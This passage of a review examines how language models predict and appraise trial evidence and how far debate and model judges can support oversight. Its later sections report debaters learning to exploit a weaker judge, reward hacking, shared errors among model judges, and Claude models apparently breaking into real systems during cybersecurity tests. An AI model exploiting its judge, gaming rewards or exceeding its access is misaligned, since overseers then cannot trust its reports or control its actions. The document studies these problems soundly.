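Models also tend to underestimate differences between countries. According to *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025), country differences in life satisfaction that were not explained by income, health and other personal factors ranged from −2.1 to +1.0, but the models mostly put them between −0.5 and +0.5. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) reports that four models put the differences between societies at less than half their measured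 size. These findings concern attitudes and well-being rather than treatment effects, but a model that underestimates how much people differ between countries will probably also underestimate how much treatment effects differ.

Sometimes it is right to expect an effect to keep its direction in a new population. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, simulated groups making foreign-policy decisions, and the effects had the same direction as in human groups in five of six comparisons. They chose this field partly because four of its prominent experiments had given effects in the same direction across several countries. A model that ignores the country will do well on such experiments, so they can't show whether it would predict an exception. Zhu and colleagues also point out that a simulation can get the average effect right but miss which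 people respond most. Predicting how the effect changes with a different mix of people requires knowing this.

### Correcting predictions with human data

Researchers often validate simulated participants by showing that they resemble real ones in one study, then use them without real participants in a related study. Hullman and colleagues call this *heuristic validation* and argue that it cannot rule out systematic errors in the new study. This approach assumes that the model's accuracy transfers to the new study, which is as uncertain as whether a treatment's effect transfers.

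Their preferred alternative for confirming a result is *statistical calibration*, which combines predictions with a smaller sample of real people. One version, which Batistoni and colleagues used, works roughly like this:

$$\hat{\tau} = \hat{\tau}_{\text{people}} + \lambda\,(\hat{\tau}_{\text{model, many}} - \hat{\tau}_{\text{model, same people}})$$

Suppose a district runs a trial with 400 residents and finds an effect of 5 points. A model's predictions of the same people's outcomes give an effect of 11, which is much too high, and its predictions for 10,000 other residents give 12. With the weight $\lambda$ set to 1, the calibrated estimate is 5 + (12 − 11) = 6. If the 400 are a random sample of the district, the model's overestimate cancels out because it affects both predictions. The remaining 1 point is the predicted difference in effect between the other residents and the 400. If the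 model's predictions turn out to be uninformative, the method shrinks $\lambda$ towards 0, which keeps the estimate close to the trial result.

The gain in precision depends on how well the model predicts individuals. For a simple average, with a very large number of predictions, calibration improves precision as much as multiplying the human sample by $1/(1-\rho^2)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between predicted and real outcomes. A correlation of 0.3 is equivalent to having 10% more participants, and 0.5 to having 33% more. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) provides software that helps researchers divide a budget between people and predictions. *Can Language Models Boost the Power of Randomized Experiments Without Statistical Bias?* (2025) reports, from simulations based on a medical trial, that the extra precision can also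 help researchers detect effect modifiers.

The human data used to correct a model's prediction have to come from the target population. Suppose researchers calibrate the model somewhere else, find that it overestimates the effect by 6 points, and subtract 6 from its prediction of 12 for the district. If it overestimates by only 1 point in the district, the true effect there is 11 and the corrected estimate of 6 is far too low. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* uses the term *comparability* for the assumption that predictions relate to real outcomes in the same way in the old and new experiments. A survey of the target population can't test this assumption for a treatment effect, because researchers need to see how people there behave both with and without the treatment.

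Training a model on a few people from the target population does not replace calibration, because the model can reproduce the errors in that small sample. Batistoni and colleagues also fine-tuned their models on a fifth of each trial, treating it as a pilot study, and the models reproduced the pilot's errors. In the Swedish pilot, the payment appeared to raise vaccination by 1.6 points. Models trained only on the pilot predicted an effect of 1.6 to 2.8 points for the remaining participants, but the effect in that group was 4.7 points.

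In Sweden, calibration improved precision by up to 15%, equivalent to adding about 250 participants to the human sample of 1,657. A simple regression on four questions about attitudes to vaccination did almost as well. In Ghana, the models added almost nothing, because the questionnaire had no such questions and vaccination depended mostly on the village, which the participants' profiles did little to predict. A health service that wanted a reliable answer for its own population would have needed a trial nearly as large as one run without a model.

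## Which ways of using a model make its appraisal more dependable?

A health service that can't run its own trial has to judge whether existing ones apply, and how it asks a model affects the answer. Researchers have tried several ways to get better appraisals from the same model, but they tested nearly all of these on risk of bias or reporting quality, so the case for using them to judge transfer is mostly inference.

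### Narrow questions and fixed rules

Reviewers who use RoB 2 answer signalling questions, and an algorithm turns their answers into ratings. A model can do both jobs, or it can answer the questions while a spreadsheet applies the algorithm. Huang and colleagues compared the two approaches using Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers on their 40 trials. For 20 of the trials, the Cochrane reviewers wanted to know the effect of assigning people to a treatment, and for the other 20, the effect of adhering to it. RoB 2 has a different set of questions about deviations from the treatment for each effect.

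The table shows how often each kind of rating matched the trained reviewers' consensus. The last column, calculated from the published counts, shows the score a program would get by always choosing the reviewers' most common rating.

| Rating | Claude rated directly | Spreadsheet computed the rating | Always the most common rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviations, adherence trials | 55% | 95% | 95% |
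| Overall, adherence trials | 70% | 90% | 100% |
| Deviations, assignment trials | 65% | 67.5% | 55% |
| Overall, assignment trials | 65% | 65% | 75% |

The gains in the first two rows are large, but the reviewers rated 19 of the 20 adherence trials as high risk for deviations and all 20 as high risk overall, mainly because few reports gave information about adherence. A program that always answered "high risk" would have done at least as well as the spreadsheet. Computing the ratings barely helped in the assignment trials, where the reviewers' ratings varied.

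The method worked on the adherence trials because Claude often ignored the algorithm and formed its own impression of each domain. It tended to choose "some concerns" even when its answers to the signalling questions implied "high risk". A spreadsheet always applies the algorithm to those answers. Some of the model's mistakes also don't show in the result, because "no" and "no information" often lead to the same rating.

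However, the spreadsheet can't correct a wrong answer that does matter. Claude once quoted a sentence saying that a psychologist had used Excel's random-number function to order the participants, then answered that there was no information about randomisation. Some questions apply only after a particular answer to an earlier one, so one mistake can lead the model to skip later questions. Huang and colleagues found that Claude was more accurate when it answered one question per message, but they dropped this approach because it was tedious and they kept reaching usage limits. Neither problem would much hinder a developer with an automated system.

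*Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* repeats the comparison with eight models and a more varied set of 201 trials. The table gives average accuracy across the five RoB 2 domains.

| Model | Direct rating | Computed rating | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 34.9% | 58.4% | 23.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 36.8% | 57.7% | 20.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 46.4% | 66.6% | 20.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.2% | 66.2% | 5.0 |
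| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.2% | 69.1% | 4.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.9% | 70.8% | 2.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 51.1% | 51.5% | 0.4 |
| GPT 5.1 | 55.4% | 55.5% | 0.1 |

The three models that gained most were also the worst at following the algorithm without help. Qwen3's direct ratings matched the ratings implied by its own answers only 51% of the time, compared with 88% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Today's best models are newer than any of these, so we should expect them to gain less.

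Computing the rating from a model's answers to narrow questions, instead of using its overall impression, can also make it less accurate. GPT 5.1's average accuracy hardly changed, but its accuracy rose from 54% to 65% for randomisation and fell from 65% to 46% for deviations from the treatment.

The same paper concludes that the stronger models often reach the right rating by faulty logic, but its figures conflict. For GPT 5.1, it reports 974 domain ratings where only the direct rating was right and 245 where only the computed rating was. Direct ratings would then be 23 points more accurate, yet the reported accuracy figures are the same for both. The two counts also make up 39% of all ratings, although the direct and computed ratings differed in only 21% of cases. The accuracy figures fit better with the paper's other results, but small gains in the table should be treated with some caution.

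Asking the model to reason step by step is simpler, but it made little difference on its own. In a separate part of the benchmark, three models gave the wrong rating 23% to 28% of the time, although they had quoted nearly the same evidence as the experts. Step-by-step reasoning changed those error rates by less than two percentage points.

There is some evidence against asking a model for a grade. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) covers 22 open-weight models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. In every model, a simple classifier could recover the evidence grade of a clinical claim from the model's internal activity, but the grades the models stated when asked were no better than chance. This shows that a model's stated grade can omit information present in its internal activity. It doesn't show that the models had assessed the evidence,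 because the classifier may be picking up features of the wording that tend to go with weak evidence.

### Why indirectness has no complete rule

RoB 2 has an algorithm that assigns a rating to every combination of answers, which is possible because each domain has a short list of questions with a few possible answers. Some GRADE domains allow something similar because they depend on numbers. *GRADE analysis*, the documentation for a meta-analysis app, has a rule that rates inconsistency as "very serious" if $I^2$ is at least 50% and the results cross certain thresholds. Its entry for indirectness contains only the words "Not developed".

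For indirectness, a fixed procedure can take a rater only as far as a list of differences, because how likely each one is to change the effect depends on the subject. Several cases in Guyatt and colleagues show why a general rule would struggle:

- In cancer trials that let patients switch treatments, raters should consider lowering certainty if a large proportion switched but needn't if few did. Guyatt and colleagues give no cut-off.
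- For patients with kidney failure, blood levels of calcium and phosphate are a poor guide to fractures and warrant lowering certainty by two levels. Bone density may be a better guide and warrant only one.
- When doctors use a drug for a new disease, evidence from the old disease may be fairly direct for the drug's harms but not for its benefits.

Someone could write a rule for each of these, but the next disease would need new rules. *Core GRADE unpacked* (Colunga-Lozano, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes flowcharts and algorithms that guide raters through the simplified system, yet that system treats each domain as a continuum. BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?* states that GRADE "cannot be implemented mechanically" and that two people may reasonably rate the same evidence differently.

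Narrow questions can still separate the facts, which a reader can check against the study report, from the judgement about whether a difference matters.

### GRADErater and the parts left to people

The GRADE Working Group is nevertheless building its official tool, GRADErater, on decision rules. According to Sousa-Pinto and colleagues, a project group wrote rules for every domain from official GRADE guidance, and GRADE experts validated them. The group also committed to transparency and human oversight. It is now evaluating the rules and interface of a first version, and will then revise the tool, present it to the Working Group and seek formal approval. Features based on generative AI will come later, so the first version mainly tests the rules rather than a language model's judgement.

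For transfer, the important design choice is whether people or a model supply the ratings that go into the indirectness rule. Kamso and colleagues tested a rule that combined ratings from two people, and a tool built that way would leave people to judge transfer. If a model supplied those ratings instead, the near-perfect agreement between the rules and human reviewers would no longer be a reason to trust the result.

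Gordon Guyatt, who helped to create GRADE, expects people to keep much of the work. Guyatt (2026), in *GRADE Meets AI*, writes that his own group is developing an AI tool for rating certainty and has found that intensive collaboration between people and AI is necessary. He lists choices that a reviewer must specify and check. Four of them bear directly on transfer:

- the PICO question
- the source of the estimate of baseline risk
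- the smallest effect that would matter to patients, for each outcome
- which subgroups to analyse, and which of them should show the larger effect

He also wants the AI to justify its key decisions so that someone with a deep understanding of GRADE can check them. He sums up the goal as "AI facilitated rather than AI taking over". In *Efficiency must not compromise trustworthiness in rating certainty and formulating recommendations*, Wu, Guyatt and Yao (2025) likewise want AI-assisted ratings to rest on the principles of Core GRADE, the simplified version of GRADE.

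These are expert opinions, and nobody has tested whether a model rates indirectness better when a person makes the four choices first. But the first three seem hard to do without. The blood pressure drugs in the first section prevented far more strokes per 1,000 patients at moderate risk than at mild risk. Without information on which patients the user has in mind, or how many prevented strokes would justify treatment, a model can't judge whether the result transfers well enough.

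Having an expert check the model's justifications is a weaker safeguard than the choices made at the start. The expert can spot a bad reason for ignoring a mismatch, but the justifications won't cover a mismatch that the model never noticed.

### Repairing unclear questions

Disagreements between people and models can reveal that a question is badly written. In *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal*, van der Kuil, Messina Coimbra and colleagues (2026) had five models apply a checklist of 21 yes-or-no questions to 38 studies of post-traumatic stress. The checklist covers how well researchers report studies that group people by how their symptoms change over time. The models' average agreement with the human ratings ranged from about 10% on one question to nearly 100% on others.

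Many of the disagreements had a simple cause. One item asked whether a paper gave the number of people in each group for *all* the statistical models its investigators had tried. The language models tended to find the numbers for one and answer yes, while the human raters answered no unless the numbers were complete. van der Kuil and colleagues split this into two items, one about the final statistical model and one about all of them. They followed four principles when revising the checklist:

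- replace vague terms with things a reader can observe
- split items that ask two questions at once
- remove follow-up questions that depend on an earlier answer
- ask only about information that a paper can reasonably be expected to report

On the same 38 studies, agreement among the five models and the human rater rose from a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60. Kappa was also about 0.60 on two new sets of studies, which covered school achievement and delinquency.

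Some of that improvement came from van der Kuil and colleagues removing four troublesome items, including the one with 10% agreement. Removing the hardest items raises agreement even if nobody judges the rest any better. They also didn't apply the original checklist to the two new sets, so there is no earlier figure to compare with the 0.60 on those sets. GPT-5 mini's kappa with the human ratings rose from 0.52 to 0.73 on the original studies, but the human ratings came from the old checklist and had to be matched to the new items.

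The first two principles would improve many questions about transfer. For example, "Are the participants similar to the target population?" is vague and combines two questions. A reviewer could instead ask whether the average age in the study is within ten years of the target's, and then whether there is evidence that age changes the effect. The fourth principle would rule out the second question, because most papers don't contain the answer. A developer who revised a transfer checklist only to increase agreement would probably delete the questions that matter most.

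### Sending disputed items to a person

Reviewers can also put each question to one model several times, or to several models, then accept the answers that match and send the rest to a person. This is known as *deferral*. It works if mistakes are erratic, because wrong answers are then unlikely to match.

Suppose two runs each answer a set of yes-or-no questions and each gets a share $\varepsilon$ of them wrong. If both are wrong on the same share $s$, they disagree on $2(\varepsilon - s)$ of the questions, and the error rate among the accepted answers is

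$$\frac{s}{1 - 2(\varepsilon - s)}$$

The table applies this to two runs that are each wrong 20% of the time.

| Questions both runs get wrong | Sent to a person | Errors among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|
| 4% (independent errors) | 32% | 6% |
| 10% | 20% | 13% |
| 15% | 10% | 17% |
| 20% (every error shared) | 0% | 20% |

Deferral cuts the error rate from 20% to 6% if the runs' errors are independent, but leaves it at 20% if the runs share every error. Reviewers normally see only the middle column, which can mislead them because deferral looks most efficient when the runs share every error.

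Repeated runs of one model probably share many errors, since they have the same knowledge and gaps. Marques-Cruz, Pinto and colleagues had a fine-tuned version of GPT-3.5 assess the quality of the same systematic reviews 60 times. Its answers to 18 of the 27 items never changed, and only 11% of the reviews showed any inconsistency. That model was also 96.5% accurate, so few of its consistent answers were wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 was similarly consistent when Wang's team tested it on ROBINS-I, but it agreed poorly with human reviewers. Sending a person only the answers that varied between runs would have caught few of those disagreements.

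Using different models helps only if they make different mistakes. One item in the study by van der Kuil and colleagues concerned whether a paper plotted the results for each statistical model, and the language models often answered yes after finding a single plot. Agreement on this item averaged about 10% across five models, so all five must have been wrong together on at least half of the papers. A reviewer who accepted unanimous answers would have accepted those errors.

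Shared errors are a particular risk for judgements of transfer. If a mismatch depends on a local fact the user didn't mention, or on an effect modifier nobody has studied, every run of every model will lack that information. Woelfle's team found that pairing a person with a model still left most PRECIS-2 items for a second person, so deferral may save little work on these questions even where it catches mistakes.

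Checking a random sample of the accepted answers would show how many errors the runs share. Serious mismatches are probably rare, so reviewers should draw most of that sample from cases where every run answered "no serious mismatch". They can also refer items to a person for reasons other than disagreement between runs, such as when the model could name no source.

### A worked sequence of prompts

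The sequence below combines these methods for one judgement of transfer. It is an illustration, and nobody has tested it.

Guyatt and colleagues describe a trial that randomly assigned more than 84,000 people in Norway, Poland and Sweden to be invited to a screening colonoscopy or not. Participation ranged from 33% in Poland to over 60% in Norway. The invitation reduced the risk of colorectal cancer by 18%, or about 2 fewer cases per 1,000 people over ten years.

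Now take an invented patient who will certainly attend if her doctor recommends it. Her risk of colorectal cancer is twice the trial's average, her local hospital has one endoscopist, and she would accept the procedure if it prevented at least 5 cases per 1,000 people like her. The doctor could send these four prompts in turn:

1. **State the target.** "Here are the patient, the procedure, the alternative, the outcome, the hospital and the smallest benefit that would justify going ahead. Restate them and list any missing facts that you would need. Do not assess the trial yet."
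2. **List the differences.** "Compare the trial as the investigators carried it out with this target. Quote the trial report for each fact about the trial, and write 'not reported' where there is nothing to quote. Do not say which differences matter."
3. **Name the effect modifier and its source.** "For each difference, name the characteristic on which the effect might depend and say whether it would make the benefit larger or smaller. Give the source: this trial, other trials, a biological mechanism or none."
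4. **Rate.** "Using only those answers, say whether each difference could move the benefit across the patient's threshold: likely, unlikely or unknown."

For the third prompt, the doctor could add the criteria for a credible subgroup effect from *Core GRADE 3* (2025). They cover whether the comparison was made within or between trials, the result of a statistical test for interaction, and whether the investigators had predicted the difference and its direction.

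Good answers might look like this:

| Difference | Effect modifier and direction | Source | Could it cross the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She will attend, but many people in the trial didn't | Attendance; larger benefit | This trial: an estimate for people in Norway who attend is about 6 per 1,000 | Likely |
| Her risk is twice the average | Baseline risk; larger absolute benefit | Other trials: relative effects seldom vary with baseline risk | Unlikely on its own (2 becomes about 4) |
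| Her hospital has one endoscopist | Skill; smaller benefit if the endoscopist often misses growths | None | Unknown |

A spreadsheet could then apply a simple rule. It leaves certainty unchanged if every answer is "unlikely", lowers it by one level for a "likely", and refers an "unknown" to a person. In this case, the doctor would have to ask the hospital how often its endoscopist finds growths, because no model could work that out from the trial report.

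The rule is too crude for the first row. Attendance would make the benefit larger, so it is no reason to doubt that the patient would gain at least as much as the average trial participant. The doctor could also use the estimate of 6 per 1,000, which is more direct. But people who choose to attend may differ from those who don't, so that estimate has a higher risk of bias, and the doctor would need to consider lowering certainty for bias instead.

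Changing the target is an easy way to check whether the model is using it. The doctor could rerun the prompts for a health service that wants to know the effect of sending out invitations and expects about half of those invited to attend. The difference in attendance should then largely disappear from the answers. If the model still rates that difference as likely to change the effect, it is probably repeating a general weakness of screening trials without comparing this trial with the target.

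## Can oversight that relies on models weighing evidence trust this judgement?

The doctor in the colonoscopy example reads every answer herself and can ring the hospital to ask about its endoscopist. In an *oversight scheme*, people rely on models to check, argue about or weigh evidence that they can't fully check themselves, often because there is too much of it. If a model misjudges whether a result transfers, they may have no other way to discover the mistake.

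| Arrangement | What it assumes about appraisal | If a model misses a serious mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| One model summarises evidence for a person | The summary includes every fact that would change the person's mind | The person never hears of it |
| One model judges another's work | The judge can tell a good appraisal from a bad one | The judge approves the work if it has the same blind spot |
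| Two models debate before a judge | An opponent will find the flaw and the judge will see whether it matters | The opponent may raise it, but the judge must still decide whether it changes the effect |

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a summary that turned out to be incomplete. The company was checking whether its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Because there were about 141,000 transcripts to check, it used an AI agent to search them, and in July it announced three incidents. The search had missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic found these in August, while assembling transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and discovered a fourth incident among them. A reader of the July announcement could have confirmed all three reported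 incidents without learning of the fourth.

Model judges can mark thousands of answers cheaply, but they can disagree about the rules, as they did over the penalty for indirect sources in EvidenceAgentBench. An overseer who used only one of those judges would not have known about the disagreement.

### The original argument for debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly. Two agents take turns making short statements, then a person decides which gave the most true, useful information. Only one agent can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. According to *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), the proposal assumes that lies are easier to refute than the truth when both sides argue as well as possible.

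If a model claims that 40 trials show a drug works, a judge working alone would have to appraise all 40. In a debate, an opposing model picks the weakest point, perhaps that the largest trial lost track of half its participants. If the first model denies this, the opponent quotes the sentence that reports it, and the judge has to read only that sentence.

Irving and colleagues make the idea more precise with an analogy to complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. Without a debate, a judge with limited computing time can settle questions in the class NP, where a correct "yes" has a short proof. With two debaters who play perfectly, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, a class that is probably much larger and includes questions such as who wins certain board games when neither side makes a mistake. The judge has to follow only one line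 of argument, because the debaters have already chosen the one that matters.

Debate works only if the judge can check the last step. That was easy in the first experiment, where two agents revealed pixels from a picture of a handwritten digit to the judge, a simple image classifier that had to name the digit. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that whether debate works in practice depends partly on empirical questions about people and the tasks they want AI to do.

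### One missed mismatch in a debate

The invented treatment from the first section prevented 8.4 heart attacks per 100 people in a trial where 80% of participants were under 65. Suppose it causes a serious bleed in 3 of every 100 people, instead of the 5 assumed earlier. A model recommends it to the district where only 25% of patients are under 65, and quotes the 8.4 without mentioning the patients' ages. A second model argues against the recommendation before a judge.

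The attacker begins with age. It quotes the trial's results for each age group (10 and 2 heart attacks prevented per 100), gives the district's age distribution and recalculates the benefit as 4.0. The judge can check every number. The defender concedes the point but argues that the district should still go ahead because 4.0 is more than 3.

The attacker then argues that three quarters of the district's older patients are frail and that the treatment does frail people more harm than good. If so, the benefit across the district is only 1.0 and the recommendation is wrong. The defender answers that the trial found no such effect and that relative effects seldom differ much between kinds of patient. Both statements are true, but the trial never recorded frailty, so neither side can quote a result from it for frail patients.

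The transcript could look exactly the same if frailty made no difference, since the attacker would have the same reason to bring it up. The judge therefore has to supply a probability. If $q$ is the chance that frailty changes the effect as the attacker claims, the expected benefit per 100 people is

$$4.0 - 3.0\,q$$

This is greater than 3 only if $q$ is below one third. The debate has made progress by turning a vague worry into a definite question, but answering it requires evidence from outside the debate, such as trials of similar drugs in frail patients.

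The case for debate is strongest when the hard part is noticing a mismatch. A person who read only the recommendation might never have thought about frailty, whereas the attacker had every reason to look for it. Debaters can also recall medical literature that the judge has never read, and each has an opponent who will point out misquotations. When there are data on the mismatch, as there were for age here, even a judge with no medical training can follow the argument to the correct number.

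The case against debate is that the judge can still go wrong after someone has noticed the mismatch. An attacker can win by raising any difference that sounds important, such as ethnic background, the year of the trial or the distance to the clinic, even though most such differences don't change the effect. The judge has to pick out the ones that do, but usually knows less about the subject than the other participants. A judge who accepts every objection will reject sound evidence, but requiring a quotation for each one would lead the judge to ignore differences that matter, such as frailty.

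Theorists have tried to deal with arguments that are persuasive but hard for a judge to evaluate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) mentions one attempt, prover-estimator debate. But whatever the rules of the debate, the judge will still lack data that nobody has collected.

### What experiments with debate have found

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier experiments on debate. Short debates did not improve judges' accuracy on questions about a text. In a later experiment, the debaters could see a text that the judge could not, and debate beat *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, right or wrong. Khan and colleagues (2024) showed that debates between stronger language models also helped weaker models judge, and that making the debaters more persuasive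 improved the results. Kenton and colleagues (2024) removed the debaters' private access to information and found that debate no longer consistently beat having the judge answer the question directly.

These results suggest that debate helps mainly by giving the judge facts it lacks. Carro and colleagues also cite work by Elasky and colleagues (2026) in which debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. It is unclear whether debaters would have that advantage on questions of transfer, since nobody has shown that models are good at judging it.

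In their own experiments, Carro and colleagues had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate claims about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as early supersonic aircraft. Each copy got three turns of up to 100 words. Non-expert judges chose between a true and a false statement before and after reading the debate.

| Judges and procedure | Correct before | Correct after | p-value |
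|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| People, debate, then a question on a related subtopic | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| Groups of people, debate and weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% | 0.068 |

The improvement in the first row is smaller than it looks. Each question had two options, so guessing would be right half the time, and the judges started below that. If the debate had only made them doubt their beliefs and guess, accuracy would still have risen to about 50%. The percentages fit a sample of 92 people, which would give the final figure a margin of error of about 10 points. Debate probably helped, but a judge who is right 58% of the time is a weak safeguard.

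Carro and colleagues write that the benefit carried over to related subtopics, but a p-value of 1.0 does not support that. The results for model judges are more worrying for anyone who wants to automate oversight. Debate improved one capable judge and may have made another worse, and in most settings it gave weaker models no gain comparable to people's.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) is closer to medicine. People judged claims about covid-19 as true or false after a debate or a consultancy, without access to the scientific articles behind the claims, and the paper concludes that debate helps. It also tested model judges on 184 climate claims. Because 146 of these were true, a judge that always answered "true" would have been right 79% of the time.

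Developers can also use debate to train models. Carro and colleagues credit Kenton and colleagues (2026) with the first evidence that this reduces *reward hacking*, in which a model scores well without doing the task as intended. But Wells and colleagues (2026) found that debaters trained with a weaker model as judge learned to exploit the judge as well as becoming more accurate at mathematical reasoning.

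All of these experiments used questions with known answers, and none tested whether judges can decide if a sound result would hold in another population. On that question, debaters may agree on the facts but disagree about what they imply. Testing this would require pairs of trials like those needed to test models' predictions, with the second trial's result hidden from the debaters and the judge.

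### Errors that models share

An attacker can raise a mismatch only if it notices it. Suppose each of two models misses 30% of serious mismatches. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of them. If the errors have a correlation of $\varphi$, and $m$ is the share that each model misses, the share that both miss is

$$m^2 + \varphi\,m(1-m)$$

If two models each miss 30% of serious mismatches and their errors have a correlation of 0.6, both would miss 0.09 + 0.6 × 0.21 = 21.6% of them. That is about 22 out of 100, compared with 9 if their errors were independent.

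Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this kind of correlation among nine models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli scored them against the majority answer of 100 people. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0.16 to 0.60 across pairs. The table applies these figures to the example.

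| Correlation between errors | Missed by both models | Share of the first model's misses that the second would catch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 9.0% | 70% |
| 0.16 (lowest pair) | 12.4% | 59% |
| 0.39 (average) | 17.2% | 43% |
| 0.60 (highest pair) | 21.6% | 28% |

At the average correlation, a second model would still catch 43% of the mismatches that the first one missed, so it is worth having. More models add less and less. Kohli converts the average correlation $\bar{\varphi}$ among $k$ judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

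$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar{\varphi}}$$

With an average correlation of 0.391, the nine models are equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 independent judges. At the same correlation, even a very large panel would be equivalent to only about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Kohli also tried more sophisticated ways to combine the votes, but they closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

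All nine models gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 items, and 9% of those answers were wrong. Kohli calculates that nine independent judges of similar accuracy would almost never be wrong when they all agreed.

Some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, because Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagreed. He allowed for this by comparing items with similar levels of human disagreement, and found that difficulty alone would have produced an average correlation of only 0.06. But models could still share a defensible interpretation that most people did not choose. The task is also much simpler than appraising a study, so the correlation for judgements of transfer could be higher or lower.

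*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. For 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% if errors were random. For 349 models on another set, it was 42%, compared with 13%. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. If that pattern continues, replacing both debaters with better models would mean that each misses fewer mismatches, but the two would share a larger proportion of the misses that remain.

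These percentages can't go into the formula above. A question about whether a mismatch is serious has only one wrong answer, so two models that both get it wrong always agree. The important figure for oversight is how often both models are wrong.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports an exploratory test on 46 difficult science questions, six of which all four models got wrong. These are too few questions to estimate a correlation, but the result is consistent with models sharing errors.

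In the Colombian test, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. Some of those answers were probably lucky guesses, but the correct answer was nearly always available to a judge who could recognise it. This favours debate over voting, because when only one model gives an answer, a vote discards it but a debate includes that model's reasons for it.

The correlations also come from models that answered questions separately. A model told to attack a recommendation may search harder and notice a mismatch it would otherwise miss. Nobody seems to have measured how much this helps. It probably helps least when both debaters are copies of one model, as in the experiments by Carro and colleagues.

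### What sways the judge

People who judge debates respond to rhetoric as well as evidence. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read debates about detective stories, in which one side accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical device: an early framing that later arguments kept returning to, a logical fallacy, unnecessary jargon or extra length. These devices moved judgements towards the side using them by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whichever side was right. The study was too small to show which device was responsible.

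Liu and colleagues used only debates in which the device had swayed at least one of six language models and had pushed none of them the other way, so ordinary rhetoric would probably have a smaller effect. But a developer who trains debaters to win also selects for arguments that work on the judge, so their larger figure may be the relevant one.

In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) gave models web pages that supported conflicting answers to contentious questions. The models relied heavily on how relevant a page was to the question and largely ignored features that matter to people, such as scientific references and a neutral tone. Those models are now old, but if newer ones behave similarly, a model judge could give more weight to a trial that matches the wording of a question than to one that better matches the patients.

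Later work has identified other influences. Liu and colleagues cite evidence that models can prefer longer answers even when the extra text adds nothing. Carro and colleagues had model judges discuss a debate in groups before answering. In groups without diversity, minority judges who were right abandoned their answer more often than minority judges who were wrong adopted the correct one, even when the correct judges had been more confident. The pattern reversed in diverse groups, which is a reason to choose judges from different developers even though such judges share errors.

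A model can also favour answers that repeat its own mistakes. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking others. Weaker models looked more accurate than they were because the key contained some of the same errors, while stronger models looked worse. A judge that assumes frailty never matters would approve an appraisal that ignores frailty and mark down a better one that correctly lowers the certainty of the evidence. A model trained on those marks would learn to leave frailty out.

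### When the evidence is about AI systems

Overseers also have to judge whether evidence about the AI systems themselves transfers. They test a model before release and want to know whether the result will hold once the model is deployed with real users, tools and tasks.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out 33 guidelines for trials that measure how access to AI affects people. It lists several common threats to external validity: unrepresentative volunteers, short artificial tasks, working conditions unlike those in deployment, and AI systems that change after the trial. It also offers a template for stating a result without overreaching. Applied to the Sierra Leone trial described earlier, the template would give roughly this:

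Over nine weeks in 12 schools in Sierra Leone, assignment to teacher-led maths lessons with Gemini's Guided Learning raised test scores by an estimated 0.258 standard deviations compared with standard lessons (95% confidence interval 0.027 to 0.488). Applying this result to other schools, tutors or ways of teaching requires more evidence.

The guidelines treat a single result as informative only about the configuration tested, which is nearly the opposite of GRADE's default assumption that relative effects carry over between kinds of patient. Both positions are sensible, because medicine has decades of trials showing which differences seldom matter, while an AI system may be obsolete before anyone repeats the trial.

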